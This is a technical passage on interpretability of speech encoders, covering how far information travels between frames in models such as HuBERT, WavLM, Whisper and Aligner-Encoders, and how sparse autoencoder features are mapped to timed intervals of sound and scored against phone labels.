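Truncation removes a lot of sound at once, so it can't show how much each distant frame contributes. For that, Meng and colleagues used gradients, which measure how much an output changes when an input changes by a tiny amount. If x(τ, k) is number k of the input at frame τ, and h(t, d) is number d of the vector at frame t, the influence of frame τ on frame t is:

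s(t, τ) = √[ sum over all k and d of (∂h(t, d) / ∂x(τ, k))² ]

They added up the influence at each time difference σ = τ − t over all frames and utterances, then scaled the totals to sum to 1 over a window of 5 seconds on each side, giving a curve S(σ). They call 1 − S(0) the model's contextualization. It is 0 if a frame depends only on its own input and approaches 1 if its own input hardly matters.

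The inputs here are the convolutional front end's output vectors, so the curve excludes the front end's 25-millisecond receptive field. In HuBERT, the curve peaks sharply at σ = 0, is roughly symmetric, and falls quickly, with nearly all of it within 0.7 seconds on each side. Contextualization rises from layer 1 to layer 7 and then levels off, and wav2vec 2.0 and WavLM follow the same pattern. An untrained transformer of the same kind has a much narrower curve, so the models learn most of the mixing.

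Meng and colleagues trained three six-layer transformers, each on labels for one task. The model that tracked pitch used the least context, the one that classified phones used more, and the one that classified words used the most. The upper layers of HuBERT use almost as much context as the phone model, so a feature found there is more likely to depend on a few neighbouring phones than on a whole phrase.

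The gradient curve seems to suggest a shorter reach than the 2 seconds found by truncation. The two results are compatible, because truncation removes hundreds of distant frames together and their small effects can add up. Gradients can also miss an effect entirely. If a feature responds only when a whole word is present, a tiny change to the word may not affect the feature, but deleting the word would switch it off.

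Another comparison shows that a large gradient doesn't imply a large effect on the output. *Do End-to-End Speech Recognition Models Care About Context?* (Borgholt, Havtorn and colleagues, 2021) studied two recognisers built from recurrent networks, which process frames one after another. One used an attention mechanism to choose which frames to transcribe, and the other was a CTC model without attention. Judged by gradients, the attention model used a wider stretch of sound. Borgholt and colleagues then used the hand-marked times in TIMIT to cut words out of sentences with a varying number of neighbouring words on each side. Both models did badly on isolated words and came close to their best with about three words on each side, and neither consistently needed more context than the other.

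All these figures describe whole vectors or final outputs, and a single feature may depend on a much shorter or longer stretch of surrounding sound. Gradients take less computation for a single feature, because its activation is one number and needs one backward pass, while a full vector in the base models needs 768. A researcher can use gradients to find which distances from the frame seem to matter, then check by replacing the sound at those distances.

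### One segment in two surroundings

A researcher can also swap the surrounding sound instead of removing it. In *Understanding Adaptive, Multiscale Temporal Integration In Deep Speech Recognition Systems*, Keshishian, Norman-Haignere and Mesgarani cut 6,184 segments of equal length from audiobooks and joined them in two different random orders, so each segment occurred twice with different speech around it. They repeated this for 23 segment lengths, from 20 milliseconds to 2.48 seconds.

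For each unit in the network and each moment relative to the start of a segment, Keshishian and colleagues correlated the unit's responses to the segments in one order with its responses in the other. If the unit depends on 200 milliseconds of sound, a 100-millisecond segment is too short to determine its response, and the correlation stays low. A one-second segment is long enough to contain everything the unit depends on at some moments, and at those moments the correlation approaches 1. They defined a unit's integration window as the shortest segment length at which the peak correlation reaches 0.75.

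The method was applied to DeepSpeech2, a recogniser with two convolutional layers followed by five recurrent ones. In the trained model, the median window grew from 58 milliseconds in the first layer to 592 in the last recurrent layer. Before training, the medians for the recurrent layers were all between 167 and 204 milliseconds. Training thus shortened the windows in the early layers and lengthened them in the later ones.

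The method needs only one number per moment, so it would work for an SAE entry without computing gradients. But an entry that is active in 1 per cent of frames would need far more speech than an ordinary neuron, because its correlation would depend on only a few segments. Random surroundings are also unnatural, and a transformer may use less context when that context doesn't make sense.

### Previous, current and next phone in one frame

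The measurements so far show the distance that information travels, but not what the information is about. Choi and colleagues looked for specific properties of neighbouring phones in the large versions of wav2vec 2.0, HuBERT and WavLM, using the hand-corrected boundaries in TIMIT and VoxAngeles.

Choi and colleagues started with arithmetic on phones. Subtracting the vector for "t" from the vector for "d" should leave the difference in voicing (vibration of the vocal cords), and adding that difference to "p" should give something close to "b". They count such an analogy as a success if the result is more similar to a real "b" than a different phone would be, though less similar than another "b" from a different utterance. The central frame of each phone succeeded about as often as the average over the whole phone, and sometimes more often, so a single frame is enough for this kind of arithmetic.

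They then used the same central frame to test properties of the phones around it. The analogies also worked for the previous and next phones, especially in later layers, but almost never for phones two positions away. In a related test, they took frames from different places in the neighbouring phones and tried to recover the phone in the middle. With WavLM, success was high throughout the middle phone, fell in the phones on either side, and was near zero beyond them. HuBERT gave a similar result on TIMIT but a weaker one on the 95 languages of VoxAngeles, and wav2vec 2.0 did poorly on both. Spectrograms worked only within the middle phone.

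To find the directions involved, Choi and colleagues took the difference between two averages. For voicing at position k, where −1 is the previous phone, 0 the current one and +1 the next:

v(voicing, k) = mean of r where the phone at k is voiced − mean of r where the phone at k is voiceless

Here r is always the vector of the current phone's central frame, and only the grouping of the frames changes. The analysis covered eight properties at five positions, from −2 to +2, in WavLM's final layer. It used only vowels for the four vowel properties, such as tongue height, and only consonants for voicing, nasality, stridency and sonority.

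Directions for different positions were nearly at right angles. On average, the directions were longest for the current phone, shorter for its neighbours and shorter still for phones two positions away. A direction's length is the distance between the two group averages, so a longer direction usually makes a property easier to read from a noisy frame.

Right angles alone are weak evidence that the model represents positions separately. WavLM's large version has 1,024 numbers per frame, and two random directions in that many dimensions are usually almost at right angles, with a cosine typically about 0.03 in size. Choi and colleagues also report that the pattern of similarities among the eight properties is the same at every position. But part of that pattern would appear even in noise, because nasals are voiced, so nasal frames go into both the nasal and voiced averages. The successful analogies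 are much better evidence for positions −1 and +1. For −2 and +2, where the analogies fail, a researcher could shuffle the labels among frames and check that the real directions are longer than the shuffled ones.

### A worked example with voicing

The phrases "nice day" and "bad stuff" both contain an "s" next to a "d", in opposite orders. Suppose each frame's vector contains +1 unit if the current phone is voiced and −1 if it is voiceless, and +0.5 or −0.5 for each neighbouring phone by the same rule. These sizes are invented, but neighbours count for less than the current phone, as in WavLM. In the table, vowels count as voiced.

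| Central frame of | Previous | Current | Next | Sum, if all share one direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "s" in "nice day" | +0.5 | −1 | +0.5 | 0 |
| "d" in "nice day" | −0.5 | +1 | +0.5 | +1 |
| "d" in "bad stuff" | +0.5 | +1 | −0.5 | +1 |
| "s" in "bad stuff" | +0.5 | −1 | −0.5 | −1 |

If the model used one voicing direction for all three positions, the vector would keep only the sum of the three values. The two "d" frames would both have a sum of +1, although one follows a voiceless sound and the other precedes one. If the three directions are at right angles, projecting the vector onto each one recovers the value for that position.

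Suppose an SAE entry has learned the direction for "the next phone is voiced". It is active on the "s" and "d" of "nice day" and inactive on the "s" and "d" of "bad stuff". A researcher who labelled its active frames would find both a voiceless and a voiced consonant among them, and might discard the entry as noise. The researcher can find out what the entry responds to by sorting the frames by previous, current and next phone in turn, and seeing which sorting best separates active from inactive frames.

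At the boundary between "s" and "d" in "nice day", the voicing of the "d" should move from the "next" direction to the "current" one. Choi and colleagues tested this on TIMIT by tracking eleven frames around each boundary where a property changed. On average, similarity to the "next" direction fell, similarity to the "current" direction rose, and the two curves crossed in the frame containing the annotated boundary. At the end of a phone, similarity shifted from the "current" direction to the "previous" one in the same way.

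### A fixed window or the phone's boundaries

Researchers have described a frame's context in two ways. It may cover a fixed amount of time, say 100 milliseconds on each side, regardless of which sounds fall in that span, or it may cover the previous and next phones, whether they last 35 milliseconds or 150. Choi and colleagues argue for the phone-based account.

A fixed window extending 100 milliseconds on each side of a sound's central frame would include only 26 milliseconds of each sound next to the 148-millisecond "sh" in "she". Around the 35-millisecond tap in "water", the same window would include more than 80 milliseconds of neighbouring sound on each side, which could include two phones.

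The gradient curves of Meng and colleagues are symmetric and depend only on time, which is consistent with a fixed window. HuBERT's success when run with 400 milliseconds of future sound is also consistent with one. In *On-device Streaming Discrete Speech Units*, Choi, Someki and colleagues (2025) shortened the attention window and made the model smaller. Together, these changes halved the computation and raised the character error rate by only a relative 6.5 per cent.

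The model could still be organised by phones. Meng and colleagues averaged over frames at every distance from a boundary. If influence dropped suddenly at each phone's edge, the drops would come at a different time for each frame and their average would still be a smooth curve. A model can also have a fixed limit on its input and still divide what is inside that limit by phone.

The crossing curves are the main evidence for phones, but they too are averages. If a frame's vector changed evenly from the centre of one phone to the centre of the next, the curves would cross halfway between the centres. For two phones of equal length, that point is the boundary, so the curves would cross there even if the model didn't represent boundaries. Phones of unequal length can separate the two explanations. When a 148-millisecond phone is followed by a 40-millisecond one, the centres are 94 milliseconds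 apart and the halfway point is 27 milliseconds before the boundary. If the curves still cross at the boundary in such pairs, gradual change can't explain it.

Choi and colleagues also plotted the similarities over the whole sentence about the dark suit and the greasy wash water. Many of them stay level during a phone and change abruptly near its edge. Every TIMIT speaker reads this sentence, so the test is fair only if the averages used to compute the directions exclude the other readings of it.

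Playing the same speech faster or slower is the most direct test, because it changes the length of every phone but not the length of a fixed window. Keshishian and colleagues did this with DeepSpeech2 and found that the windows kept the same length in milliseconds until about midway through the network, then stretched and shrank with the speech in later layers. They saw similar results in a purely recurrent and a purely convolutional network, though the effect was stronger in the recurrent one.

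DeepSpeech2 has no self-attention and was trained with transcripts, so the result may not hold for WavLM. Still, the result suggests that each account may be right for different layers. For now, it makes sense to plot an early-layer feature against time in milliseconds, and a late-layer feature against both time and position within the phone.

### Encoders that move words to the first frames

In everything described so far, frame 50 still corresponds mainly to the sound at about one second, but training can remove this connection completely. In *Aligner-Encoders*, Stooke, Prabhavalkar and colleagues (2025) trained a speech recogniser in which frame u must contain the information for token u of the transcript.

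Their encoder for audiobooks has 17 layers of a type called Conformer, which adds a convolution to each self-attention layer. Its front end produces one frame every 40 milliseconds. A small decoder then reads the frames from the beginning. It takes one frame, outputs one token, moves to the next frame, and stops when it outputs an end marker. The training loss compares frame 1 with token 1, frame 2 with token 2, and so on:

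loss = − sum over tokens u of log p(token u | frame u, earlier tokens)

Frames after the last token don't enter the loss. For a sentence of 12 tokens, the first 12 frames have to hold the entire sentence, although they correspond to less than half a second of sound. The decoder can't use any other frames, so the encoder must move the information into those 12.

Stooke and colleagues looked at the attention weights to find where the move happens. In the layer 4 head they plotted, each frame drew mostly on nearby frames. By layer 13, the pattern was broad and hard to interpret. In layers 14 and 15, the first 12 frames drew on 12 places spread in order across the recording. The researchers saw this in every attention head of those two layers and for every recording they examined.

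Attention weights can mislead, so a second check used the output of a conventional recogniser, trained on top of the frozen lower layers, to estimate where each token's information was. This was repeated with more and more layers frozen. The information stayed near its original time until one particular layer, where all of it moved to the front of the sequence. That layer also had the clearest pattern in the attention weights.

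The resulting recogniser gets 2.3 per cent of words wrong on the easier test set of LibriSpeech, compared with 2.8 for a CTC model of the same size and 2.1 for the best conventional system in the comparison. When Stooke and colleagues played the audio backwards in training, the encoder still learned to put the tokens in the right order. The recogniser fails on recordings much longer than those in its training data. In a recording 1.5 times as long as any of them, the encoder moved only part of the sentence into place.

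Lee and Mimura (2026), in *Scaffolding Self-Transduction with Alignment Attention Mask for Aligner-Encoder ASR*, intervened in the move directly, using token times from another recogniser to restrict some attention heads in one layer. Through those heads, frame u could draw only on sound close to token u. When they kept this restriction during testing, the word error rate fell from 3.9 to 1.2 per cent on the easier test set, but this version can't be used in practice because it needs the correct transcript. When they removed the restriction early in training, the error rate still fell to 3.5 per cent.

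The restriction helped most in recordings longer than 17 seconds, where it cut errors from 11.7 to 1.3 per cent. So most of this model's mistakes in long recordings come from moving information to the wrong frame or not moving it at all.

The restriction worked best in layers 14 and 15, which agrees with the earlier result. The two results are not fully independent, because both encoders have 17 layers. Lee and Mimura also added a CTC loss at layer 12, which requires the tokens to be readable in order there and may have delayed the move until after that layer.

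Partway up the layers of such a model, frame numbers change from marking time in the recording to marking token order. Suppose the sixth token of a sentence occurs 4 seconds into the recording. Its features should be active around frame 100 in layer 10, but in the sixth frame in the top layer. A plot that multiplied the top layer's frame numbers by 40 milliseconds would place those features about 3.8 seconds too early.

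### Speaker information in silent frames

Even when information about a word stays in the frames where the word is spoken, other information can collect in different frames. In *Silence is Sweeter Than Speech*, Feng, Hsu and Lee (2022) found that HuBERT's silent frames identify the speaker better than its speech frames do.

They divided each recording's frames into ten equal parts, averaged the frames in each part, and trained a classifier that could give each part its own weight. The last part always contributed most and also contained the most silence. When they cut the test recordings into pieces and shuffled the pieces before running HuBERT, the piece that had been last still contributed most from its new place in the middle, so its contribution depended on its content and not on being last.

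Feng and colleagues then added silence one tenth as long as the recording and trained a separate classifier on each part. The table gives the share of speakers each classifier identified correctly.

| Part of the recording | No added silence | Silence added at the front | Silence added at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Added silence | – | 49.9% | 53.6% |
| Part 1 | 41.8% | 33.7% | 38.2% |
| Part 5 | 43.4% | 37.8% | 42.5% |
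| Part 10 | 42.3% | 41.6% | 35.4% |

The added silence contains none of the speaker's voice, so the information the classifier used must have come from the rest of the recording. Self-attention may have carried it, but the base version of HuBERT also normalises its first convolutional layer over the whole clip, and that normalisation could carry some information about the voice into silent frames.

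The other rows suggest that normalisation isn't the whole explanation. Silence at the front lowers accuracy by 8.1 percentage points in the part next to it but by only 0.7 points in the part furthest away. Silence at the end lowers it most in part 10. Normalisation would affect all the parts similarly, so this pattern fits better with Feng and colleagues' explanation that the silent frames gather speaker information that nearby speech frames would otherwise hold. Training a classifier on silent frames straight from the front end would show how much speaker information they hold before any self-attention.

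One possible reason is that a silent frame has little else to represent. The effect also has a small practical use. Adding a tenth of silence at the start raised speaker identification accuracy over the whole recording from 80.7 to 82.4 per cent for HuBERT Base, and from 73.9 to 74.8 per cent for wav2vec 2.0. Doubling the silence removed the gain.

No one seems to have published a replication. *A framework for analyzing concept representations in neural models* (2026) studies speaker and phone information in HuBERT's eleventh layer, but only on frames that contain speech, so it can't confirm or contradict the result. Speech frames hold speaker information too, since Shen and colleagues identified speakers from single frames of wav2vec 2.0 with 95 per cent accuracy.

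An SAE entry that is active only in pauses may not represent silence. It could represent a low voice or a particular speaker, and be active only where no phone competes with it. A researcher can check by comparing pauses from many speakers, since an entry that responds to silence should be active in all of them.

### Which encoders keep sound in its place

How far information can move depends on what the training loss requires of each frame.

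| Encoder | What the loss requires | Likely displacement |
|---|---|---|
| wav2vec 2.0, HuBERT, WavLM | A hidden frame must predict the sound or group at its own time | Phone information stays, with neighbours and speaker added |
| CTC recogniser | The letters must come in the right order | A few frames earlier or later |
| Whisper encoder | The decoder must find the words somewhere in the 1,500 frames | No limit from the loss |
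| Classifier that averages all frames | The average must identify the clip | No limit from the loss |
| Aligner-Encoder | Frame u must predict token u | Everything moves to the front |

The models trained on hidden frames are the safest for matching, at least for phones. Whisper is riskier, because its decoder can attend to any frame and nothing penalises the encoder for storing a word in the wrong place. Still, in the smallest Whisper model, the encoder's information about a word seems to stay roughly at the time the word was spoken. EllenaR replaced 25 frames of the encoder's output, from 3 to 3.5 seconds, with frames from an input that contained only padding. The words "answer hot questions" disappeared from the transcript and the others remained. Replacing the first 50 frames removed the first two words.

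This result comes from one clip and one small model, and the test covers only what the decoder needs to write the words. EllenaR also found that the padding frames after the speech attend back to its end. Features for the last word could therefore be active in frames that contain no sound, which is another reason to discard the padding.

### Shifting and editing the sound

A time-shift test can show whether a feature moves with the sound. The researcher adds one second of silence (exactly 50 frames) before the speech, runs the encoder again and compares the two activation traces. The shift should be a whole number of frames. Otherwise, each frame would receive slightly different samples, and that alone would make the traces differ.

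If a(t) is the trace before the shift and b(t) the trace after it, the researcher looks for the lag k with the highest value of:

C(k) = sum over all frames t of a(t) × b(t + k)

A feature that moves with its sound gives k = 50. A feature tied to a fixed place in the window, such as the start of Whisper's 30 seconds, gives k = 0. So does a feature in the top layer of an Aligner-Encoder, because silence adds no tokens. Adding a short spoken word instead of silence distinguishes these last two. The feature tied to the window still doesn't move, but the Aligner-Encoder feature moves one frame for each token in the word.

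Whisper pads every clip to 30 seconds, so adding silence at the front just removes some padding at the end. For wav2vec 2.0 and HuBERT, the extra silence would change the clip's length and the statistics of the first layer. The researcher can avoid this by comparing a clip with one second of silence after the speech to a clip with one second of silence before it.

The time-shift test detects features tied to a frame number, but it can't detect a constant distance between a sound and the feature that responds to it. When the speech moves 50 frames, a feature for "the next phone is voiced" moves with it, just as a feature for "this phone is voiced" does. So does a feature that always activates 100 milliseconds late.

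To find such a distance, the researcher has to change one sound and leave the rest alone. If a feature tracks current voicing, replacing the "d" in "nice day" with a "t" of the same length should change the feature in the frames of the "d". If the feature changes during the "s" sound of "nice" instead, it depends on the next phone. Similarly, if replacing the speech on both sides of a pause with another person's voice changes a feature inside the pause, the feature carries information about the speaker, even though the sound in the pause has stayed the same.

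## Sparse dictionaries: from a feature's activations to intervals of sound

The features of a sparse autoencoder (SAE) come without labels, so a researcher has to use each feature's activation trace to identify the matching intervals of sound. The choice of threshold alone can change a feature's timing score from mediocre to nearly perfect.

### Rewriting a frame as a few dictionary entries

An SAE has two layers, an encoder and a decoder. Aparin, Sadekova and colleagues (2026), in *AudioSAE*, write them as:

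f(x) = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec f(x) + b_dec

Here x is one frame's vector, f(x) lists one activation per dictionary entry, and x̂ is the reconstruction of x. Each column of W_dec is one entry's direction, which the decoder multiplies by that entry's activation. Training reduces the squared distance between x and x̂, while the function σ or an extra term in the loss keeps most activations at zero.

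The oldest way to make an SAE's activations sparse is an L1 penalty, which adds λ times the sum of the activations' absolute values to the loss. Top-k instead keeps the k largest activations in each frame and sets the rest to zero. Batch-Top-k pools the activations of n frames and keeps the n × k largest.

Suppose k is 2, the first frame has activations 5, 4, 3 and 1, and the second has 2, 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1. Top-k keeps 5 and 4 from the first frame and 2 and 0.5 from the second. Batch-Top-k keeps the four largest of all eight activations, which are 5, 4 and 3 from the first frame and 2 from the second.

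In Sadov's experiments on Whisper, L1 tended to give a lower reconstruction error than Top-k, but some L1 runs broke down during training where Top-k runs finished. Aparin and colleagues tried Top-k, Batch-Top-k and Jump-ReLU, and chose Batch-Top-k because it did slightly better.

Each sparsity rule can change when a feature seems to start and stop. An L1 penalty shrinks all activations, so weak activity at the edges of a sound may disappear. With Top-k, a feature can drop out of a frame because other features have grown, even if its own value hasn't changed.

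With Batch-Top-k, the cut-off also depends on other frames. Aparin and colleagues keep the 50 × n largest activations across a clip of n frames. Strong activity at the end of a clip can therefore raise the cut-off and shorten a run at the beginning, even without self-attention. A later paper using the same SAEs, *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders* (Aparin, Popov and colleagues, 2026), describes exactly 50 active entries in every frame, which would remove this effect. Anyone reusing the released SAEs should check which rule the code applies. One fixed cut-off for all recordings avoids the problem.

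### Training on shuffled frames

Aparin and colleagues trained a separate SAE on each of the 12 encoder layers of HuBERT base and of Whisper small. Each SAE has 6,144 entries, eight times the length of a frame's vector. With k at 50, the average entry is active in 0.8 per cent of frames.

Each SAE trained for 200,000 steps on batches of 2,500 frames, or just under 2,800 hours of sound in total. About 40 per cent of the frames came from speech, 45 per cent from music and 15 per cent from other sounds. The program filled a buffer with 250,000 vectors and drew each batch from it at random, so each batch held 50 seconds' worth of frames from different recordings.

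The loss is a sum over single frames, so nothing in it favours an entry that stays active from one frame to the next. When an entry stays active for six frames in a row, it's because the encoder's vectors for those frames are similar, which makes the run good evidence about the encoder. But the loss also doesn't prevent the SAE from using one entry for the first half of an "sh" and another for the second half, or prevent an entry from switching on and off during the sound.

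Some SAEs outside audio do link neighbouring positions. *Temporal Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) divides the dictionary for a text model into high-level and low-level entries. An extra loss term makes the activations of the high-level entries similar for adjacent tokens and dissimilar for tokens from different samples. The dissimilarity requirement keeps these entries from satisfying the term by never changing. The low-level entries have no such constraint and capture whatever changes from token to token. *Interpreting Video Representations with Spatio-Temporal Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) extends the idea to the same patch in consecutive video frames, and finds that the extra term competes with reconstruction for the few entries that can be active.

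Nobody seems to have published an SAE for speech or other audio with a temporal term in its loss. A term that favours similar activations in neighbouring frames could smooth away short sounds along with the flicker, unless those sounds ended up among the unconstrained entries. The tap in "water", for example, lasts only one or two frames. Long runs of activation would also be weaker evidence about the encoder, because the loss would have encouraged them.

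### From a trace to an interval

Getting from a trace to an interval takes four steps:

  1. Choose a threshold and mark every frame where the activation is above it.
  2. Join neighbouring active frames into runs.
  3. Merge runs that have only a short gap between them, such as one frame.
  4. Convert the first and last frame of each run to seconds.

For HuBERT, a run from frame a to frame b covers the sound from 0.020a to 0.020b + 0.025 seconds, if we use the receptive fields. Here is an invented trace, for a phone that lasts from 1.000 to 1.080 seconds:

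| Frame | 48 | 49 | 50 | 51 | 52 | 53 | 54 | 55 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation | 0.1 | 0.6 | 1.4 | 2.0 | 0.3 | 1.1 | 0.7 | 0.1 |
| Centre inside the phone? | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |

With a threshold of 0.5, frames 49 to 51 form one run and frames 53 and 54 another. Merging across the gap at frame 52 gives a single run from 49 to 54, which spans 0.980 to 1.105 seconds.

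Four scores compare the run with the label:

precision = active frames inside the phone / all active frames

recall = active frames inside the phone / all frames inside the phone

overlap score = time that the run and the phone share / time that either of them covers

onset lag = start of the run − start of the phone

If the merged gap counts as active, the run has six frames, four of which are centred in the phone. Precision is 4/6, or 0.67, and recall is 4/4, or 1. The run and the phone share 80 milliseconds and together cover 125, so the overlap score is 0.64. The onset lag is −20 milliseconds because the run starts before the phone.

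If we raise the threshold to 1.0, only frames 50, 51 and 53 are active. After merging, the run goes from frame 50 to frame 53, or 1.000 to 1.085 seconds, and the overlap score rises to 0.94, even though the feature and the sound are the same. A researcher should therefore choose the threshold on one set of recordings and report the scores on another, or show how the scores change over a range of thresholds.

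Measuring intervals by receptive fields also puts Whisper at a disadvantage. Suppose a Whisper feature is active in frames 50 to 53, the four frames whose centres fall inside this phone. Their receptive fields run from 0.9675 to 1.0925 seconds, again 125 milliseconds, so this well-timed feature gets the same 0.64 as the HuBERT feature with an extra frame at each end. Counting frames by their centres is better for comparing the two models.

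The onset lag has the same problem. If a feature comes on at the first frame centred inside a phone, that centre is 10 milliseconds after the boundary on average. The receptive field starts 12.5 milliseconds before the centre in HuBERT and 32.5 in Whisper. Measured from the start of the receptive field, the average lag would be −2.5 milliseconds in HuBERT and −22.5 in Whisper, so the Whisper feature would seem to come on a whole frame before the phone. Measuring from the centre of the first active frame and subtracting 10 milliseconds gives an average lag of zero for both.

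The overlap score also depends on the length of the sound. If a feature is active for one extra 20-millisecond frame at each end, the score is 0.79 for a 148-millisecond "sh", 0.67 for an 80-millisecond phone and 0.47 for a 35-millisecond tap. Label errors also lower the score. If an aligner places an 80-millisecond phone 12 milliseconds late, which is about MFA's mean boundary error on TIMIT, even a perfectly timed feature scores 0.74. Scores for different phones are therefore hard to compare unless the phones are about equally long.

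One occurrence of a sound is never enough to show how well a feature matches it. Precision has to include all the frames where the feature was active in other sounds, and recall has to include the occurrences of the sound that the feature missed. Aparin and colleagues found that many of the features they examined closely were active mostly on particular vowels, but not on every occurrence of them. Such a feature has high precision and low recall. Averaging its overlap score over only the occurrences where it was active would hide the misses.

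### Phone labels and the any-of-fifty rule

Aparin and colleagues labeled features with phonemes instead of computing overlap scores against phones. They took 1,000 clips of LibriTTS, a collection of audiobook speech, with phone times from MFA, and gave a feature a phoneme's label if that phoneme filled more than half of the feature's active frames. They then tested the labels on 1,000 clips, counting a frame as correct if at least one active feature had the right label. In the last layer, accuracy was 0.92 for Whisper and 0.89 for HuBERT.

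The rule behind these high numbers is generous. Suppose 50 features are active in a frame, and each has one of 40 phone labels at random. The chance that no label is right is (39/40)⁵⁰, or 0.28, so the frame would count as correct 72 per cent of the time.

| Labelled features active in the frame | Chance that at least one is right |
|---|---|
| 10 | 22% |
| 20 | 40% |
| 50 | 72% |
| 100 | 92% |

The 72 per cent is only an illustration. The figure may be lower because fewer than 50 labelled features may be active at once. The majority rule leaves some features without a label, and Aparin and colleagues count a feature as active only above a threshold. But common phones probably have more features than rare ones, which raises the chance of a match. If ten phones made up 60 per cent of both the frames and the labels, for example, random labels would be right 77 per cent of the time.

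The missing baseline is easy to compute by shuffling the labels among the labelled features, leaving the activation traces unchanged, and scoring the same clips again. This keeps the number of active features and the share of each phone the same. If the shuffled labels scored 0.75, the 0.92 would still be a clear improvement, but a much smaller one than it seems.

A second baseline would replace the trained dictionary with a random one, because good reconstruction is weak evidence that a dictionary has found the features the model uses. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested SAEs on artificial data with known features. The SAEs explained 71 per cent of the variance but recovered only 9 per cent of the true features.

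The rule is also a weak test of timing. At the boundary between "sh" and a vowel, features for both sounds may be active for several frames. Each of those frames counts as correct whichever side of the boundary it is on, so a feature could last 40 milliseconds too long without lowering the accuracy. A stricter test would allow one answer per frame, such as the label of the most active feature. Precision and recall for each feature would be even more informative.

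Majority labels can also mislead when a feature responds to a preceding hiss. If one vowel usually follows the hiss, the feature gets that vowel's label. If no phone reaches 50 per cent, the feature gets no label and is excluded from the test.

A phone also depends on features that do not carry its label. In a separate experiment, Aparin and colleagues used recordings of five people saying the letters of the alphabet. One or two features were enough to recognise a given vowel, but they had to remove 1,152 features, or 19 per cent of the dictionary, to make the letter "A" nearly unrecognisable. With a more constrained classifier, removing 160 to 400 was enough. They trusted the larger number more, although they had fewer recordings than features, which makes an unconstrained classifier unstable. By either estimate, a vowel's main feature can be inactive while other features still identify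 the vowel.

A few features have passed a more direct test. Sadov's dictionary for the smallest Whisper model has an entry that seemed to respond to "th". When he lowered its activation, "th" disappeared from several places in the transcript. This shows that the decoder uses the entry, but not how closely its activation follows the sound.

### Features for the start and end of speech

Aparin and colleagues found that in layer 11 of HuBERT, feature 3249 marks where speech begins and feature 3081 marks where it ends. Averaged spectrograms around each feature's active frames suggested these roles. Both features were among the five whose activity differed most between speech and other sounds. Similar features appeared in several layers of both models.

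The evidence for their timing is a plot of the two traces above a waveform, without lags, precision or recall. It is also unclear which edges the pair marks, because Aparin and colleagues describe them as the edges of speech but write in their appendix that they were searching for the edges of words.

To count as specialised for speech at the level of frames, a feature had to be active in a share of speech frames at least 4 percentage points higher than its share of other frames. If feature 3249 met this condition, it is active for at least 40 milliseconds per second of speech on average. A ten-second utterance has only one beginning, so a feature that marked only the beginning would have to stay active there for at least 400 milliseconds. It seems more likely that feature 3249 also responds to some word beginnings, or to speech that resumes after a short pause.

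A researcher could settle the matter with TIMIT by measuring onset lag and recall separately for the first word of an utterance, for words after a pause and for words in the middle of a phrase. TIMIT's hand-marked times are important here because MFA's errors are largest at the edges of utterances.

Aparin and colleagues also have indirect evidence that some features are active late. They compared feature traces with EEG, recordings of electrical activity from the scalp, for 19 people listening to 15 minutes of an audiobook. Their model treats the signal r at time t as a weighted sum of a feature's earlier values:

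r(t) = sum over all lags τ of w(τ) × s(t − τ) + error

A large weight at a lag of 200 milliseconds means the EEG tends to change 200 milliseconds after the feature does. Of the 1,000 features tested from each model, about 1.5 per cent of HuBERT's and 1 per cent of Whisper's had a significant weight at some lag between 0 and 500 milliseconds.

Some of the lags were close to zero, which seems too fast because the brain needs time to process a sound. Aparin and colleagues point out that the encoder has access to sound on both sides of a frame, and that a feature may become active only at the end of a word or sound. By then, the listener's brain has had time to respond to the beginning. Onset lags against word and phone labels would test this explanation, but Aparin and colleagues don't report any.

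### TIMIT's labels without TIMIT's times

Parra (2025), in *Interpretable Sparse Features for Probing Self-Supervised Speech Models*, used TIMIT, so hand-marked phone times were available for every frame. He trained an SAE on 762,438 frames from the last layer of a large HuBERT model fine-tuned for speech recognition. The dictionary has 4,096 entries, and he set an L1 penalty to leave about 3 per cent of them, or 123, active in each frame.

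Parra plotted the ten entries with the highest variance and marked the frames where each one exceeded its own 99th percentile. He compares the resulting short bursts to the firing of nerve cells. But this threshold makes any feature look sparse, because it keeps exactly 1 per cent of the frames, or about 7,600. It also limits recall. A feature that followed a phone filling 5 per cent of the recordings could have a recall of at most 20 per cent.

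Parra then averaged each entry's activation over all the frames of each phone class. Four entries were most active on affricates ("ch" and "jh"), and several others were more active on stops such as "t" than on vowels. Three were active in every class. He concludes that the entries are only partly specific, and that labels or linguistic knowledge would help to interpret them.

Averaging over a class discards timing, so an entry that is strongly active only in the first frame of every affricate can have the same average as one that is weakly active throughout. TIMIT marks where each affricate starts, so the same data could also have provided onset lags and overlap scores. These would be especially useful for this model, because fine-tuning to output letters can move information a few frames away from the sound.

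### Counting clips instead of frames

Many audio datasets have one label for a whole clip, such as "laughter" or "jazz". Researchers who use them usually check whether a feature was active anywhere in the clip. Suppose a feature is active for one frame in every ten-second recording of speech. It is then active in 100 per cent of the clips but only 0.2 per cent of the frames.

Clip counts also depend on clip length. A feature that activates at random in 0.5 per cent of frames activates at least once in 53 per cent of three-second clips and in nearly all 30-second ones. If the speech clips are longer than the other clips, such a feature will look specialised for speech.

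Aparin and colleagues counted both by clips and by frames, and got different results for the same layers. By clips, the share of Whisper's features that are specialised for speech peaks at about 13 per cent in the middle layers and drops to a few per cent by layer 7. By frames, it rises from about 2 per cent in layer 6 to 3.5 per cent in layer 7. They suggest that some layers encode speech more locally than others. The percentages aren't comparable, because a feature needed a difference of at least 30 percentage points to count as specialised by clips and only 4 by frames. Still, the opposite trends are a reason not to use clip counts to decide which layer to search for short sounds.

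They also used labels to search for features that respond to particular human sounds. For each feature, they tried a series of thresholds and kept the feature if its best F1 was above 0.5. A feature in HuBERT's layer 4 reached 0.6 for whispering, and both models had features for laughter, sighs and sneezes. Because the best score is picked from 6,144 features and many thresholds, it will be somewhat too high and should be checked on a second set of recordings.

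Kawamura and colleagues also scored their neurons by clips. They divided a neuron's share of active clips in each class c by the sum of its shares over all classes to get p(c), then took the entropy:

entropy = − sum over all classes c of p(c) log p(c)

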